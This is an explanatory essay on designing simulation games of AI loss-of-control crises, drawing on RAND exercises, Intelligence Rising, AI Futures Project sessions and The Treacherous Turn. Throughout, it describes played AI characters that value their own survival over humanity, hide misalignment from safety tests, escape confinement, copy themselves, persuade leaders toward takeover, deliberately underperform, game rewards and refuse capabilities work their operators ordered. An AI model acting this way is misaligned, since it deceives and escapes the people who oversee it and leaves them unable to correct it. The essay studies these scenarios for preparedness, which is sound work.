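# How to design simulations of AI loss-of-control crises

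## What does the designer of an AI loss-of-control exercise have to decide?

In an AI loss-of-control exercise, people act out a crisis in which an AI system no longer does what its operators want. They play presidents, company heads, safety researchers and sometimes the AI system itself, usually for a few hours. The method comes from wargaming, which armies have long used to train officers and which analysts applied to nuclear catastrophe as early as the 1960s. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues trace their own game to July 2017, when three researchers from Oxford and Cambridge tried out an unstructured role-play about AI strategy (*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, 2024). Think tanks and forecasters have since built other games.

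The reason to use a game is that nobody yet knows which factors would matter most in a loss-of-control crisis. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue in *Infinite Potential* that researchers can learn how the parts of the problem are related from people's decisions and disagreements in an invented crisis. How much they learn depends heavily on the choices the designer makes before the game starts.

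### The working vocabulary

An exercise, or game, is a structured session in which people take roles and make decisions in an invented situation. If they do this mainly by talking around a table, it is a tabletop exercise. One example is Robot Insurgency, which the research organisation RAND ran four times in 2025. Each time, 11 to 14 people played the US president's senior security advisers, meeting after a fictional cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles.

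A turn is one cycle of decisions and results that represents a stated span of game time. The RAND players had two turns, a week of game time apart. An inject is an event or piece of information that the staff feed into the game. At the start of the second turn, players learned through the main inject that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot readily stop or correct it. In Robot Insurgency, the agents had begun to take over factories, and players in every run doubted that the United States could shut down the machines at risk on a wide scale.

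The facilitator runs the session and leads the discussion. RAND's facilitator did this in character, as the National Security Advisor who had called the meeting. The umpire (some games say game master) decides the results of players' moves, which wargamers call adjudication. If the government team in Intelligence Rising, the game that grew out of the 2017 role-play, tries to nationalise a technology company, the umpire decides what happens. In small games one person does both jobs. A bigger game may have a control cell, whose staff work out of the players' sight, handle secret moves and play every role that has no player. In Intelligence Rising, the facilitator does some of this work by privately resolving moves that a team hides from the others.

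A system is misaligned if its goals differ from those its developers meant it to have. Steven Adler, who played the AI in a session run by the AI Futures Project, rolled dice for his character's values and got a system that would choose its own survival over doing right by humanity. Takeoff is the period in which AI systems speed up AI research and capabilities rise quickly. These games usually base their takeoff on *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and four co-authors. In it, a fictional company uses one model to improve algorithms at 1.5 times the normal pace, and the next model raises that to three times the normal pace. Adler's character also became more capable over the rounds, including at training its own successors.

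### Four games

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, runs an exercise that grew out of the roughly 25 tabletop sessions that informed that scenario. About a dozen people play, many of them with a background in AI or national security. In Adler's session, Adler played the AI, others played a US president and a chief of staff, and one person represented the whole AI safety community. A member of the project guides the session, each half-hour round represents a few months, and AI abilities rise at the pace the scenario forecasts. Sessions last five hours or more, and one player said his lasted over six.

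Intelligence Rising has the longest published record. Researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State University turned the early role-play into a structured game in 2019, and a charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, has maintained it since 2022. The 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues review, from September 2020 to July 2024, were run for AI companies, insurers, think tanks, university courses and student groups, among others. Usually 8 to 12 people play, in teams of two or three. Two teams play states and two play technology companies, all trying to develop AI that would transform society. Each turn, every team describes a couple of policy moves in its own words and divides up its research effort without seeing the others' choices. The facilitator then resolves all the choices at once. According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a description by the Cambridge centre where much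 of the work took place, a turn represents two years, and a game often covers ten to fourteen years and takes about four hours. The five versions include an online game, a board game and a free-form role-play for large groups.

RAND's Day After AGI exercises are the shortest of the four, except perhaps The Endgame. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a contested term for AI that can match people at every intellectual task. Ten to 16 players get two hours and need no preparation. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead, and they question the expert, argue about objectives and options, and recommend a course to the president. The crisis then develops, usually for the worse, and they repeat the process. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds. The format has also spread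 to Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France at which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members.

D. Scott Phoenix made The Endgame to show to AI executives at a conference. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, by a game designer who joined a test run in Berkeley. (A megagame is a role-playing game for dozens of people in teams.) About 40 players took part in teams of three, including OpenAI, the US government, "Capital", "The Public" and "The AI". Over three rounds, the teams made deals and declared their actions, and the game master announced the results. A player who had also done the AI Futures exercise remembered The Endgame lasting an hour and a half.

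### What each game is for

These games look similar but have different purposes. RAND wants to find out what a government would lack in a crisis, so its staff record the judgements on which the players' advice depended, the capabilities they wished they had, and the plans they wished somebody had already written. RAND wants many groups with varied experience to take part, so the exercise is short and requires no preparation. Nobody plays the AI, and the second turn is scripted, so that every group faces the same crisis and analysts can compare their notes. Robot Insurgency produced a fairly specific list of needs, including faster ways to work out who is behind an attack and a means of shutting down selected machines instead of all of them.

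Intelligence Rising is mainly a teaching game. CSER says it is meant to make radically transformative AI and its risks feel plausible to people in government, companies and universities, to teach them the main lessons of AI governance research, and to study how they think about the subject. A teaching game has to work for many kinds of player and with different facilitators, so the designers replaced much of the early free play with fixed resources, set lines of research and a standard way to resolve moves. CSER reports that sessions then became more consistent and required less expertise from the facilitator. Some length seems unavoidable. A shortened version takes about three hours, but Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the designers, says in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* that long efforts to shorten it further did not work.

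The AI Futures exercise is mainly for exploration. *AI 2027* has two endings, and the game lets players look for others, so the ending has to stay open and someone has to play the AI using their own judgment. That takes hours and a guide who knows the subject well. The Endgame had to be quick to teach, and Phoenix dropped nearly everything that would have slowed it down. Players had no budgets or stocks of computing power, and only their sense of character and the game master's discretion limited what they could do.

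A designer can want several of these things together. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* lists data, public education and fun as goals but suggests that they compete. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, sees no reason to assume that what entertains is also a useful guide to the future. He was writing about novels and films, but a game with paying players faces much the same pressure to entertain. However, the player who had tried both the short Endgame and the long AI Futures session thought the two had taught about the same amount. That is one person's impression, but it gives some reason to doubt that longer games must teach more.

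### One move, four unknowns

Suppose that halfway through a session, the player who heads an AI company announces, "We don't trust our newest model. We're switching it off." Someone has to settle four things before anyone can tell what this leads to.

The designer first has to decide what goals the AI has. If its goals are the ones its makers intended, the company only loses some ground to its rivals. If it is misaligned, it may have prepared for the crisis. An umpire who chooses between these during the exercise largely decides how the crisis ends. Rolling dice at the start would remove that power, but the roll might produce a well-behaved AI, and a dozen participants would then spend the day without practicing for a dangerous one.

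The designer also has to decide what the model can do. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, draws attention to factors outside the model: the setting in which it works, the resources it can reach, and the permissions its operators have granted. To decide realistically what happens after the shutdown order, an umpire would need a record of all these, including whether the model can copy itself elsewhere and whether it has the password of anyone in the building. No game that lasts an afternoon keeps such a record, so designers use a capability score or the umpire's sense of what is plausible instead.

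The designer also has to decide who knows about the order. If the company head says it aloud, the person playing the AI hears it, whereas a real model might or might not be reading the company's messages. Passing the order on a slip of paper is more realistic, but somebody has to read the slip and work out who would notice the order while the other players wait.

The last unknown the designer has to settle is how long a shutdown takes. The newsletter post *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* recounts an exercise in Washington, D.C., based on *AI 2027*, in which the AI went openly rogue and the players agreed to unplug it worldwide. This took them a few months of game time. By then a highly capable system was hiding on a few computers, and at the end the players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else, so they had lost. This alarming result rested on two estimates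 that nobody could check: the months the shutdown took and the players' closing guess about what a hidden superintelligence could do. If the shutdown had taken three days, the same decision might have worked.

More detail on each of the four unknowns makes the game more realistic, but for it to be playable, meaning that newcomers can grasp it and keep it moving, the answers have to come within a minute or two. The easiest way to get a detailed answer quickly is to let a well-informed umpire make it up, but then the umpire's opinions decide the outcome. Designers can bind the umpire with rules, but full rules take too long to learn and short ones leave out most of what matters. They can also write the next turn beforehand, as RAND does. Nobody in the room then has to rule on the shutdown, but the shutdown can't change what happens next.

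In The Endgame, a game master who did nothing but rule on moves would have a little over two minutes per team each round, because forty players in threes make about 13 teams and three rounds in an hour and a half leave half an hour per round. The player who compared it with the AI Futures exercise complained that both could respond to clever strategies only as well as quick, improvised rulings allowed. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that Intelligence Rising also needs a good deal of on-the-spot judgement. Even its practised facilitators have differed over, for instance, how to decide how safe an advanced AI system is, and the whole shutdown example depends on that question.

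A larger budget eases the conflict but doesn't remove it. A full-scale wargame can last a week, which gives a large staff of umpires and note-takers time to work through each move properly. But it may take a year to plan, and few officials or executives can spare a week to take part.

A designer who wants that one announcement to have a believable result has to make at least these decisions:

- Who acts for the AI: one player, a team, the umpire or a script. The Endgame gave it a team of three, and some testers could not tell whether they were facing a superintelligence or criminals who had got hold of one.
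- How the AI gets its goals, at what point in the session, and who learns what they are.
- When its abilities rise, and whether the players can hurry or delay that.
- How much time a turn covers. A shutdown lasting a month disappears inside a two-year turn of Intelligence Rising, whereas RAND's second turn would arrive before it had finished.
- Who rules on a move, and whether by judgement, by weighing the players' arguments or by fixed rules.
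- Which moves players may hide, and how others can find them out.
- Which events the staff write in advance, such as the warning sign that made the company head suspicious.
- Who sits at the table and in which roles, including whether anyone plays the safety researchers who would have raised the alarm.
- What the players are trying to achieve. A company head who wins by staying ahead of the competition will think hard before switching off the best model in the building.

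## How can a person play an AI system with goals of its own?

Designers have put the AI into these exercises in three ways. The AI Futures Project assigns a player to play it. In Intelligence Rising, the AI is a technology that the state and company teams develop and own, and no one plays it. RAND writes the AI into the scenario, so players read and argue about it but don't interact with it.

If a player heading an AI company ordered its newest model switched off, each exercise would handle the order differently. RAND's staff would record it as advice to the president and continue with the next turn as written. In Intelligence Rising, the company would probably lose some progress along a line of research. In the AI Futures exercise, the person playing the AI at the same table would hear the order, or hear about it later, and start working out how to survive it.

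### A technology, an event or a character

Intelligence Rising is a game about the people who build AI. In one version of its rules, a team can win by safely developing a transformative technology, but everyone loses if a team develops one without enough safety measures. These rules treat misalignment as a product defect, and players seem to learn why sensible people would release the product anyway. According to Axios, the game's developers found that technology firms in the game tend to fall into a race in which they stress safety to governments but often neglect it internally. Governments that think they are losing sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its system. An AI character would add little to these lessons and might distract from them. But without one, the AI cannot lie to its owners about how safe it is or offer one team a deal against another. Players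 also cannot practise containing it, because the disaster ends the game under those rules.

In RAND's Robot Insurgency, players first had to work out who had attacked them. Smith and colleagues found that players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent. If somebody at the table had been playing the AI, the others would have known it was responsible. Having nobody play the AI therefore makes the start of such a crisis more realistic. But once the group settles on a response, nobody acts to counter it, so analysts can learn what officials would want to do, but not whether it would work against an opponent that adapts.

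A person playing the AI adapts and may do things that the staff never thought of. The weakness of this design is that the result depends on who plays the AI. Two people with the same goals and powers can play it quite differently, so we may learn something about AI from a surprising outcome, or only something about the person who played it.

### What the AI player does

When Adler played the AI, a dice roll first determined that his character would value its own survival above humanity's good. The character was not evil, and the preference mattered only if the two conflicted.

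An AI with a goal like this has no reason to act against anyone until somebody threatens it, so the player has to decide what counts as a threat. Deleting the model obviously does. Retraining it to have other values might, and so might building a better model to replace it. Two players who disagree about whether replacement is a threat could end up in very different games.

More detailed goals settle more of these questions. Thomas Kwa, an AI researcher, took part in an AI Futures session in which the AI sought power within some ethical limits and also wanted, to a degree, to follow its spec, the document in which a developer sets out how its models should behave. The players used OpenAI's spec. The AI read it as putting principles such as human rights first and obedience to the system prompt second, the system prompt being the standing instructions that whoever runs a model gives it ahead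 of any user's request. So when a power struggle broke out inside an American AI company, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write that prompt, a question that would hardly have come up if the AI's goal had simply been to survive.

Once its goals are set, the AI works for the other players, mostly as an adviser. Kwa concluded that once AI passes a certain level of ability, everyone of strategic importance has to have AI advisers. This gives the AI player access that no one else has. For example, two rival heads of state may refuse to speak to each other while both ask the AI what to do. In Kwa's session, the AIs used any conflict between humans to advance their own goals.

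The player also acts in secret. A misaligned system that reveals itself too early gets switched off, so the player has to decide which moves to hide and for how long. Kwa's session suggests that hiding may take little effort. The American companies' safety tests missed the misalignment because they mainly checked for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway. Kwa added that good tests for power-seeking or persuasion don't really exist, since it is hard to construct situations in which to run them. He arrived at these points by taking the character's goals seriously and asking how it would behave under test.

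Meanwhile the character grows stronger, and Adler expected it to become smarter than its player fairly quickly. In the early rounds, a knowledgeable person can play the AI more or less realistically, as a useful but limited system that is easy to monitor. Later, the player has to consider whether the more powerful AIs that the character trains will share its goals.

In his separately published takeaways, Adler also described his surprise that China had its own AI. The dealings between the AIs mattered more than he had expected. If a simulation has only one AI player, that player can only help people or work against them. If it has two, each AI may also treat the other as an ally, a rival or a witness who could expose it. Adding a second AI requires another person able to play the part and a way for the two to talk without the other players hearing.

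### Playing something cleverer than the player

No human can accurately play a superintelligence, an AI that can out-think the best humans at nearly everything. Adler admitted that his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's. The other players in his session had an easier task, since a person with a background in national security can imagine fairly well what a president might do.

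Some results are still useful, because a human player will mostly err by understating what a superintelligence could do. If the human side beats the AI player, it may only have beaten a person with a mediocre plan, so the win offers designers little reassurance. A win by the AI player with modest powers is stronger evidence, since a real superintelligence could presumably have done at least as well. But this holds only if the player earned the win, because an umpire who granted the AI every power it asked for learns nothing from its victory.

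A person playing an AI system falls short of a real one in several ways. Few people can say in detail how to break into a power company. The player gets the same half hour as the president to play out a few months, in which a real system could do far more thinking. A real system could also run many copies of itself, each working on a different task. The player also lacks the judgement to see a good strategy that nobody else in the room would see. Each remedy that designers have tried or proposed makes up for some of these gaps, but none makes up for the lack of judgement.

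Know-how is the easiest thing to give a person playing an AI, because the rules can supply it. The player doesn't need to explain how to launch a cyberattack if the rules say that an AI at this level can launch one. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* proposes such rules for a successor to The Endgame. The AI players would start as little more than spectators and gain abilities as the companies released better models. They might first carry out cyberattacks, then persuade people to act, and then take control of money, computing power and even military units. The other players would not know how far the AI had got. By roughly the sixth tier of abilities, it would be almost unstoppable unless the whole world dropped everything to fight it. The designer argues that a game in which humanity and the AI start out level would be boring and would teach the wrong lesson, since much of the fear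 of misaligned AI is that it might creep up on people.

Under this proposal, some players would have little to do for the first part of the game. A more serious drawback is that whoever decides that the AI becomes unstoppable at tier six is making a forecast, and that forecast shapes the ending as surely as an umpire's ruling would. People can at least read the forecast beforehand and dispute it.

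### Thinking as a budget in The Treacherous Turn

The most complete rules for playing an AI come from The Treacherous Turn, a tabletop role-playing game like Dungeons & Dragons rather than a policy exercise. The players jointly act as one misaligned AI in the modern world, and the game master plays all the humans who try to stop it. The game began as a project that Kokotajlo mentored at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams work on AI safety problems (Kokotajlo, 2023, *The Treacherous Turn is finished!*). An earlier sketch, *Two AI-risk-related game design ideas*, described a game that a group of friends could enjoy in an evening, set in as realistic an AI takeover as possible.

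The rules of The Treacherous Turn divide the AI's mind among the players. According to *Web Tool*, a description of the game's companion software, each player typically controls one of the AI's specialisations, such as physical, digital, agentic or epistemic theory, and manages its upgrades and insights. Over the campaign, this gives the group a growing record of what its AI understands, so the players don't have to simply claim that it is brilliant.

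The AI has a budget of compute points, which the players spend on computational actions that take game time to finish. The software tracks the points, the progress of each action and the turns, mostly in what the rules call long mode. It has templates for the most common actions and handles dice rolls, background events and arithmetic for the game master. The players keep plans they are still discussing in a separate log and mark each one green once the AI has carried it out.

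In The Endgame, a player could announce a cyberattack and hope the game master would allow it. In The Treacherous Turn, a group that puts its points into one computation has fewer left for the next, and both sides can see from the tracker what is still running. The game master still has to decide how the humans react, but does not have to guess how much the AI can think about at once.

In the starter scenario, A Game Called Reality, an AI built to play games finds itself in an unfamiliar one that awards points for expressions of human happiness. *AI Takeover Tabletop RPG*, a call for test players, places the AI in a nursing home, where it can see a much larger world outside that it cannot reach, so it looks for the internet. The Treacherous Turn's *Downloads* adds that the scenario starts at a stage called Confinement and that many of the obstacles are digital, although the AI has no digital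 theory. This is a clever limit, because players who would otherwise just say "we hack the network" have to find another way out, perhaps through the residents and staff. The scenario can show newcomers that an AI may have reasons to escape and ways to try even if the score it maximises sounds harmless and it has no talent for hacking.

The game also gives the players plenty of time, which partly makes up for the slowness of human thought. The test sessions lasted three to four hours, with a follow-up a week later, and a whole table could spend an hour on a decision that the AI would make in a moment.

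The Treacherous Turn has a large gap as a way to study a crisis, because one game master plays every government, company and engineer, so nobody learns how a real cabinet would respond. When a reader of *The Treacherous Turn is finished* found the talk of safety off-putting, the reply was that the team had optimised the game almost entirely for fun and that realism added to it. The starter scenario also rewards players who attempt outlandish plans, so a successful escape in the game is weak evidence that such an escape would work. The game's value is closer to that of red-teaming, the security practice of taking an attacker's point of view in order to defend better.

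A designer could still borrow the compute budget for a crisis exercise. A half-hour round would be too short for the full accounts, but an AI player could divide, say, five points between advising, hiding, research and copying itself. The player would have to make choices that an umpire could check, and the human players could take points away by seizing a data centre.

### Better plans, more time and more heads

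An umpire can also do some of the AI's thinking. The player states an aim, such as getting a copy of the model out of the building, and the umpire works out a method or improves the player's clumsy one. This quickly makes up for gaps in the player's knowledge, since an umpire who has watched many sessions will know more tricks than a new player.

It works less well for judgement, as the Washington exercise in *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* shows. The players thought the hidden AI would probably win by manipulating people, by hacking, or by some method they would never think of. An umpire can't judge a method that nobody can describe. If the umpire allows it anyway, the AI can hardly lose, and the players learn only what the umpire believes, whereas losing to a specific trick would teach them what to guard against. If the umpire insists on a plan that people can follow, the players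 also lose something, because the AI is only as clever as the people present.

Giving the AI player more information is a more practical way to help them outwit the other players, because they don't have to be a genius to use it. A model that a company uses for its daily work might read a large part of the company's messages. The staff can imitate this by giving the AI player copies of notes that other players believe are private, though someone has to copy the notes and decide which ones the model could have seen.

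Extra time is harder to find during the session, because stopping the clock for the AI player to think makes a dozen people wait. The player could instead plan during the breaks, or receive the goals several days early and arrive with plans for the likely crises. Early preparation works poorly for the later rounds, because by then the other players have usually done something nobody planned for.

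The Endgame had three people play the AI. A team can split up, so that one member advises the president while another plots, which imitates a system running as several copies fairly well. Keeping one another informed uses up part of the time this saves. A comment on *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* proposed letting an online audience play the AI. Hundreds of people working together could consider far more options than any team in the room.

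Having a crowd play the AI through a public chat would supply speed and breadth, but the crowd would struggle to keep a plan secret and would have to agree on what the AI wants before pursuing it. A crowd that sent in fifty schemes a round would also overwhelm an umpire whose rulings are already rushed. Somebody could choose the best few, but that person would in effect be playing the AI.

A language model could take the seat instead. In the nearest test, a model played Russia, not an AI, in an Arctic wargame for defence attachés. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from the National Security Institute (NSI) at George Mason University, reported that the model's Russia was highly rational. NSI warned that such behaviour can understate leaders' psychology, regime incentives and political volatility. This would matter less for an AI character, which has no regime to hold together. NSI also concluded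 that a credible adversary needs clear, detailed objectives and a decision process that people can inspect. Both would help an umpire judge an AI's hidden moves.

A model might not scheme convincingly. It might imitate the rogue AIs of fiction, as a human player might, and an exercise that used one model throughout would repeat that model's habits in every run. The designer who wanted to improve The Endgame doubted that fifty copies of a coding model could replace its players, since the point was to watch people act on emotion and self-interest. That is a good reason to keep people in the human roles, but it does not apply to the AI's role.

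### One AI, a few, or millions

In real life, a company runs many copies of a model, and other companies run copies of theirs. Kwa's session had a handful of AI factions, and the AI player sometimes set AIs with different system prompts against each other.

One critic argued that a game with only one to four AIs gets the situation badly wrong. In the critic's view, an AI's goals today come mostly from its prompt and the software around it, while the developer's spec acts more as a limit on those goals, so copies of the same model that do different jobs for different people have different goals. If this continues, the critic argued, the world will contain thousands or millions of equally clever AIs with different goals.

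Kokotajlo, who had taken part in the same exercise, accepted that there would be thousands or millions of factions but replied that they would not be equal in size. The AIs running in OpenAI's data centres had essentially the same prompt, or a few versions designed to work together for the company. They made up 20 per cent of the world's AI population at the start of the game and slightly more than half at one point. The five largest factions held about 90 per cent of the computing power, the money and the access to powerful people. He therefore thought it reasonable to treat the world as one to four factions plus a crowd of minor AIs, which could cause trouble or warn others but had little power.

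The reply is strongest for the period when a company keeps its best model to itself. The copies then do one organisation's work, mostly on AI research, and a single player can represent them. It is weaker once customers have the same model. A data centre may then run a large share of the world's AI, but its copies serve millions of people with opposing interests, so the size of that share is little help in predicting what they would do together. The players had considered this difference. In one phase of the game, the leading model was not on public release, and one AI with nearly half of the world's computing power was far ahead of the others. In another phase, the public had access to the best AIs. These public AIs did not change the outcome much, though one participant thought they could have if development had paused.

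The shares are useful to a designer whichever side is right. The umpire can update them on a card each round to show the AI player how much each faction can do. The umpire could also play the minor AIs, or they could go to a spare player who can only raise the alarm.

The number of AIs can also determine who wins. In the Washington exercise, the players had unplugged every AI that might have been able to compete with the rogue one, and *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* lists this as one reason they lost. They could not have lost this way in a game with a single AI, because there would have been no other AIs to unplug.

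### How persuasive is the AI?

Kwa's main lesson from his session was that an AI can effectively take over the world by persuasion early on, when it is very persuasive but not yet superhuman. In his account, leaders come to depend on AI advisers because their rivals have them, and the advisers exploit every quarrel between the leaders. People under the AI's influence may then rewrite its spec to reflect its values. At that point, a misaligned AI that had followed its instructions and accepted correction becomes dangerous without having broken a rule.

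He was not sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in these exercises. But he concluded that if a system might follow its spec and also be highly persuasive, it is perhaps safer to design it to accept correction and avoid undue influence over its users.

The doubt is reasonable, because a game has no good way to measure persuasion. The AI player can try to persuade the other players directly, but they know who is playing the AI and are on their guard, and the player is no more persuasive than usual. Or the umpire can announce that the president now trusts the AI completely. The person playing the president then has to act out a belief that nobody has persuaded them to hold, and the umpire decides how strong the effect is. Players may also give in more easily than real leaders would, since they risk nothing and a takeover makes a better story.

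Designers could partly check whether the AI's advice persuades human players by having them write down their plans before a round, receive the advice, and then write down their plans again. If players change their plans only when the umpire tells them to, the designer has built the persuasion into the game and should not report it as a finding.

### The AIs that would not build their successors

Designers of takeoff scenarios expect the AI to speed up AI research, but in some sessions the AI players would not do it. In one AI Futures exercise, every AI was misaligned, and they basically refused to set off a rapid takeoff because they did not think they could control the resulting superintelligences, which was the same problem their makers had with them.

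In another game, the American AI followed its spec and wanted people to flourish, but the Trump administration had taken over the company and the AI did not trust the new leadership. It refused to continue capabilities research until people it trusted were in charge, though it was still willing to sabotage China's progress because the race was continuing. In a third game, a well-meaning Western AI deliberately underperformed whenever the other players tried to draw out its abilities. They were horrified because they thought it was misaligned. Its player explained afterwards that the AI had been ensuring a smooth transition.

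There is a serious argument for the first refusal. If nobody knows how to give an AI the goals they want, a misaligned AI doesn't know either, and a more powerful successor with other goals threatens it as much as it threatens people. But the AI may reason, as humans do when they justify racing, that if it holds back, another company's AI will go ahead. Training may also favour systems that believe convenient things, such as that current safety techniques will work well enough on the next model. Or the safety problem may be too hard for people but solvable by a slightly smarter machine, in which case the AI has less to fear. Even then, an AI that solves the safety problem when ordered to improve capabilities has still disobeyed.

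A person made each of these choices, and many of the people who play these games care a great deal about AI safety. A player who thinks it is reckless to build a superintelligence without knowing how to control it may well give the AI the same belief, whereas a real system might regard its successor as a continuation of itself, or have no feelings about successors at all. The American AI's demand for leaders it could trust may also partly reflect its player's opinion of the administration. Refusal is also a good move for that player, since an AI without an army can bargain with the one thing everybody needs from it. One participant in the second game thought it was unrealistic because it began with an optimistic mixture of goals, in which the AI followed its spec except for a short-sighted habit of gaming its rewards.

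Designers can test how much of the AI character's behaviour comes from the player. They can specify the character's attitude to its successors in the instructions, rather than leaving the player to invent it, and vary that attitude between sessions. They can give the same goals to several people, including some who think the danger is exaggerated, and see who refuses. The person playing the AI can also write down the reason for each important move as they make it, because after the game they will remember whichever reasons make the best story.

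## How does a game decide whether its AI is misaligned?

Before anyone can play an AI that puts its own survival first, somebody has to give it that preference. The designer can write it into the scenario, leave it to dice or let the umpire choose. This matters because the same order to switch off the AI can be wise or foolish depending on the AI's goals.

### Misalignment as a premise

RAND's staff decided whether the AI was misaligned when they wrote Robot Insurgency, and the players learned the answer in the second turn. *The Treacherous Turn is finished* explains that players of The Treacherous Turn act together as the misaligned AI, so they have nothing to find out. Neither group of designers needed a view on how likely misalignment is. A cabinet can practise for a rogue AI without one, just as people can hold a fire drill without estimating how often buildings burn down.

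If the AI is misaligned in every game, players get little practice in deciding whether to trust it. Officials invited to an exercise about loss of control can guess that the AI will be misaligned, and if that guess is always right, they have no reason to weigh the evidence.

### A draw before the first round

In the AI Futures Project's exercise, the person playing the AI draws its starting goals at random, and they can be aligned, misaligned or a mix of the two. Adler, who rolled dice for them, explains that the project's team and many AI researchers, including Adler, believe nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want, so the first powerful AI might or might not happen to share human values. Rolling dice puts the players in roughly the same position.

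The AI player knows the result immediately, but the other players have to work it out from how the AI behaves. In at least one session, they learned it only after the game. Because the AI has definite goals from the first round, its advice and refusals can contain real clues to those goals.

The goal draw also implies that training has already settled the AI's values by the time play begins. That assumption is defensible, because Kwa's session began about nine months before superintelligence, when the model that mattered might well have been in training already. But it limits the person playing the AI safety community, who can help expose the AI's goals or argue for a delay but cannot improve those goals.

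The designers choose the list of goals and the odds of each, and the odds affect which strategy makes sense. A player in a similar exercise pointed out that it matters how many possible worlds turn out well if nobody blunders. If most draws produce a decent AI, the humans' main task is to avoid ruining a good outcome, for example by starting a war over data centres. If few do, they need to turn a losing position around or stop AI development altogether. Players who don't know the odds can't tell which situation they are in. Real leaders can't either, which is a good reason not to announce the odds.

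### Goals that are only partly wrong

Some of the most interesting results of a draw are AIs with a mixture of aligned and misaligned goals. Adler's AI was one, since its preference for its own survival mattered only in a conflict. A company might work happily with such a system for years and discover the problem only when it tried to replace it.

The American AI that followed its spec was also a short-sighted reward hacker. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the makers did not intend, such as changing the test a program has to pass instead of fixing the program. A short-sighted reward hacker cares about its score on the current task and makes no long-term plans, so it might cheat constantly without ever trying to seize power. Even this fairly mild combination could do a lot of damage if a company relied on the AI for safety research, because the results might look excellent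 but be worthless.

The AI in Kwa's session, which sought power within ethical limits, was harder to detect. A test can reveal misalignment only if a misaligned AI would respond differently from an aligned one, and the American companies tested for flagrant misconduct, which both would avoid. If asked to sabotage a hospital, for example, this AI would refuse for the same reasons as an aligned one, even if it did not know it was being tested. The two would behave differently only where the AI could gain influence without flagrant wrongdoing, for instance by steering a leader who had come to rely on its advice. To test for that, a company would have to recreate a long relationship with a powerful person.

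Such a pass is only weak evidence that the AI is aligned, as an invented example shows. Suppose the AI's goal comes from a list of ten equally likely goals, of which four are aligned, two are flagrantly misaligned, and four involve seeking power within ethical limits. The tests catch only the two flagrant cases. Before the tests, the chance that the AI is aligned is 40 per cent. A clean result leaves eight possibilities, four of them aligned, so the chance rises to only 50 per cent. A company head who releases the model because it passed therefore has an even chance of releasing one that is not aligned.

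An umpire who has not worked out in advance which tests would expose the AI's goal may announce a pass or a failure more or less at random. The designer can prevent that by noting those tests next to each goal on the list.

### A roll at deployment

Nobody plays the AI in Intelligence Rising, so it needs no goals until a team is ready to release a transformative system. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the slides that introduce players to the game, lists two such systems, AGI and comprehensive AI services (CAIS), in which many specialised systems do the work instead of a single agent. The team must then pass a dice roll that Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the RTAI (radically transformative AI) safety check. Safety work completed earlier in the game improves the odds.

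Nobody, including the facilitator, knows whether the system is safe until that roll. The designers thus assume that preparation makes safety more likely but does not guarantee it. Each team that deploys a system rolls separately, and one unsafe system leads to a bad ending for everybody. Teams have to roll even if they have negotiated a good agreement, so cooperation cannot replace solving the technical problem.

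By this stage the players are used to taking risks on dice rolls. According to the slides, the facilitator resolves ordinary actions with several six-sided dice, counting each 5 or 6 as a success. The chance of at least one success is a third with one die and about 70 per cent with three. A team whose hacking attempt fails can usually try again in the next round, but a team that fails the safety check cannot.

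In one online game, the players had agreed to stop nearly all research into new AI capabilities. The player running Alphabet, Google's parent company, broke the agreement and went for AGI, reasoning that if somebody was going to try, it should be the company with the most AI talent and safety research. One of the two people playing the United States had wanted a ban on such research from the start, but supported the attempt because Alphabet's chances of a safe roll seemed reasonable and the alternative was a Chinese victory. Afterwards, this player was disturbed at having gambled with the whole world, a reaction that a lecture on racing would probably not have produced.

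Alphabet's attempt failed, and China won control and later deployed CAIS. The ten-sided die came up safe. China had first spent years checking its safety procedures, whereas Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that teams in their games did not delay deployment. China may have waited because by then no rival could overtake it.

### What a ten-sided die teaches

The numbers in this example are invented. A team that deploys a transformative AI rolls a ten-sided die. With no safety research, the system is safe only on a roll of 1 or 2. Each completed safety result adds one safe number, so with three results the system is safe on a roll of 1 to 5. If several teams deploy, each rolls its own die, and the ending is good only if every system is safe.

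| Safety results held by each team | Safe numbers | Good ending, one team deploys | Good ending, two teams deploy | Good ending, four teams deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–2 | 20% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 1–5 | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 6 | 1–8 | 80% | 64% | 41% |

A team playing alone would learn that each safety result adds ten percentage points to its chance of a good ending. Two teams would also learn to share. If each has three results and these cover different problems, pooling them gives both teams six, and the chance of a good ending rises from 25 to 64 per cent without any new research. A careful team can still be put at risk by a careless one. If one has six results and the other has none, the chance of a good ending is 16 per cent.

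These lessons depend on the numbers the designer chose. A designer who thinks half-solved alignment is nearly useless could keep the safe range at 1 and 2 until the sixth result and then extend it to 8. A team that couldn't finish all six would then gain nothing from its safety research and might as well put its researchers on something else. A designer who expects AI to be fairly safe by default could start the range at 1 to 8, and players would soon learn that safety research hardly matters.

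Rolling separate dice also assumes that companies' failures are independent, although companies that use the same safety technique would probably fail together. If a single roll counted for two teams with six results each, the chance of a good ending would be 80 per cent instead of 64.

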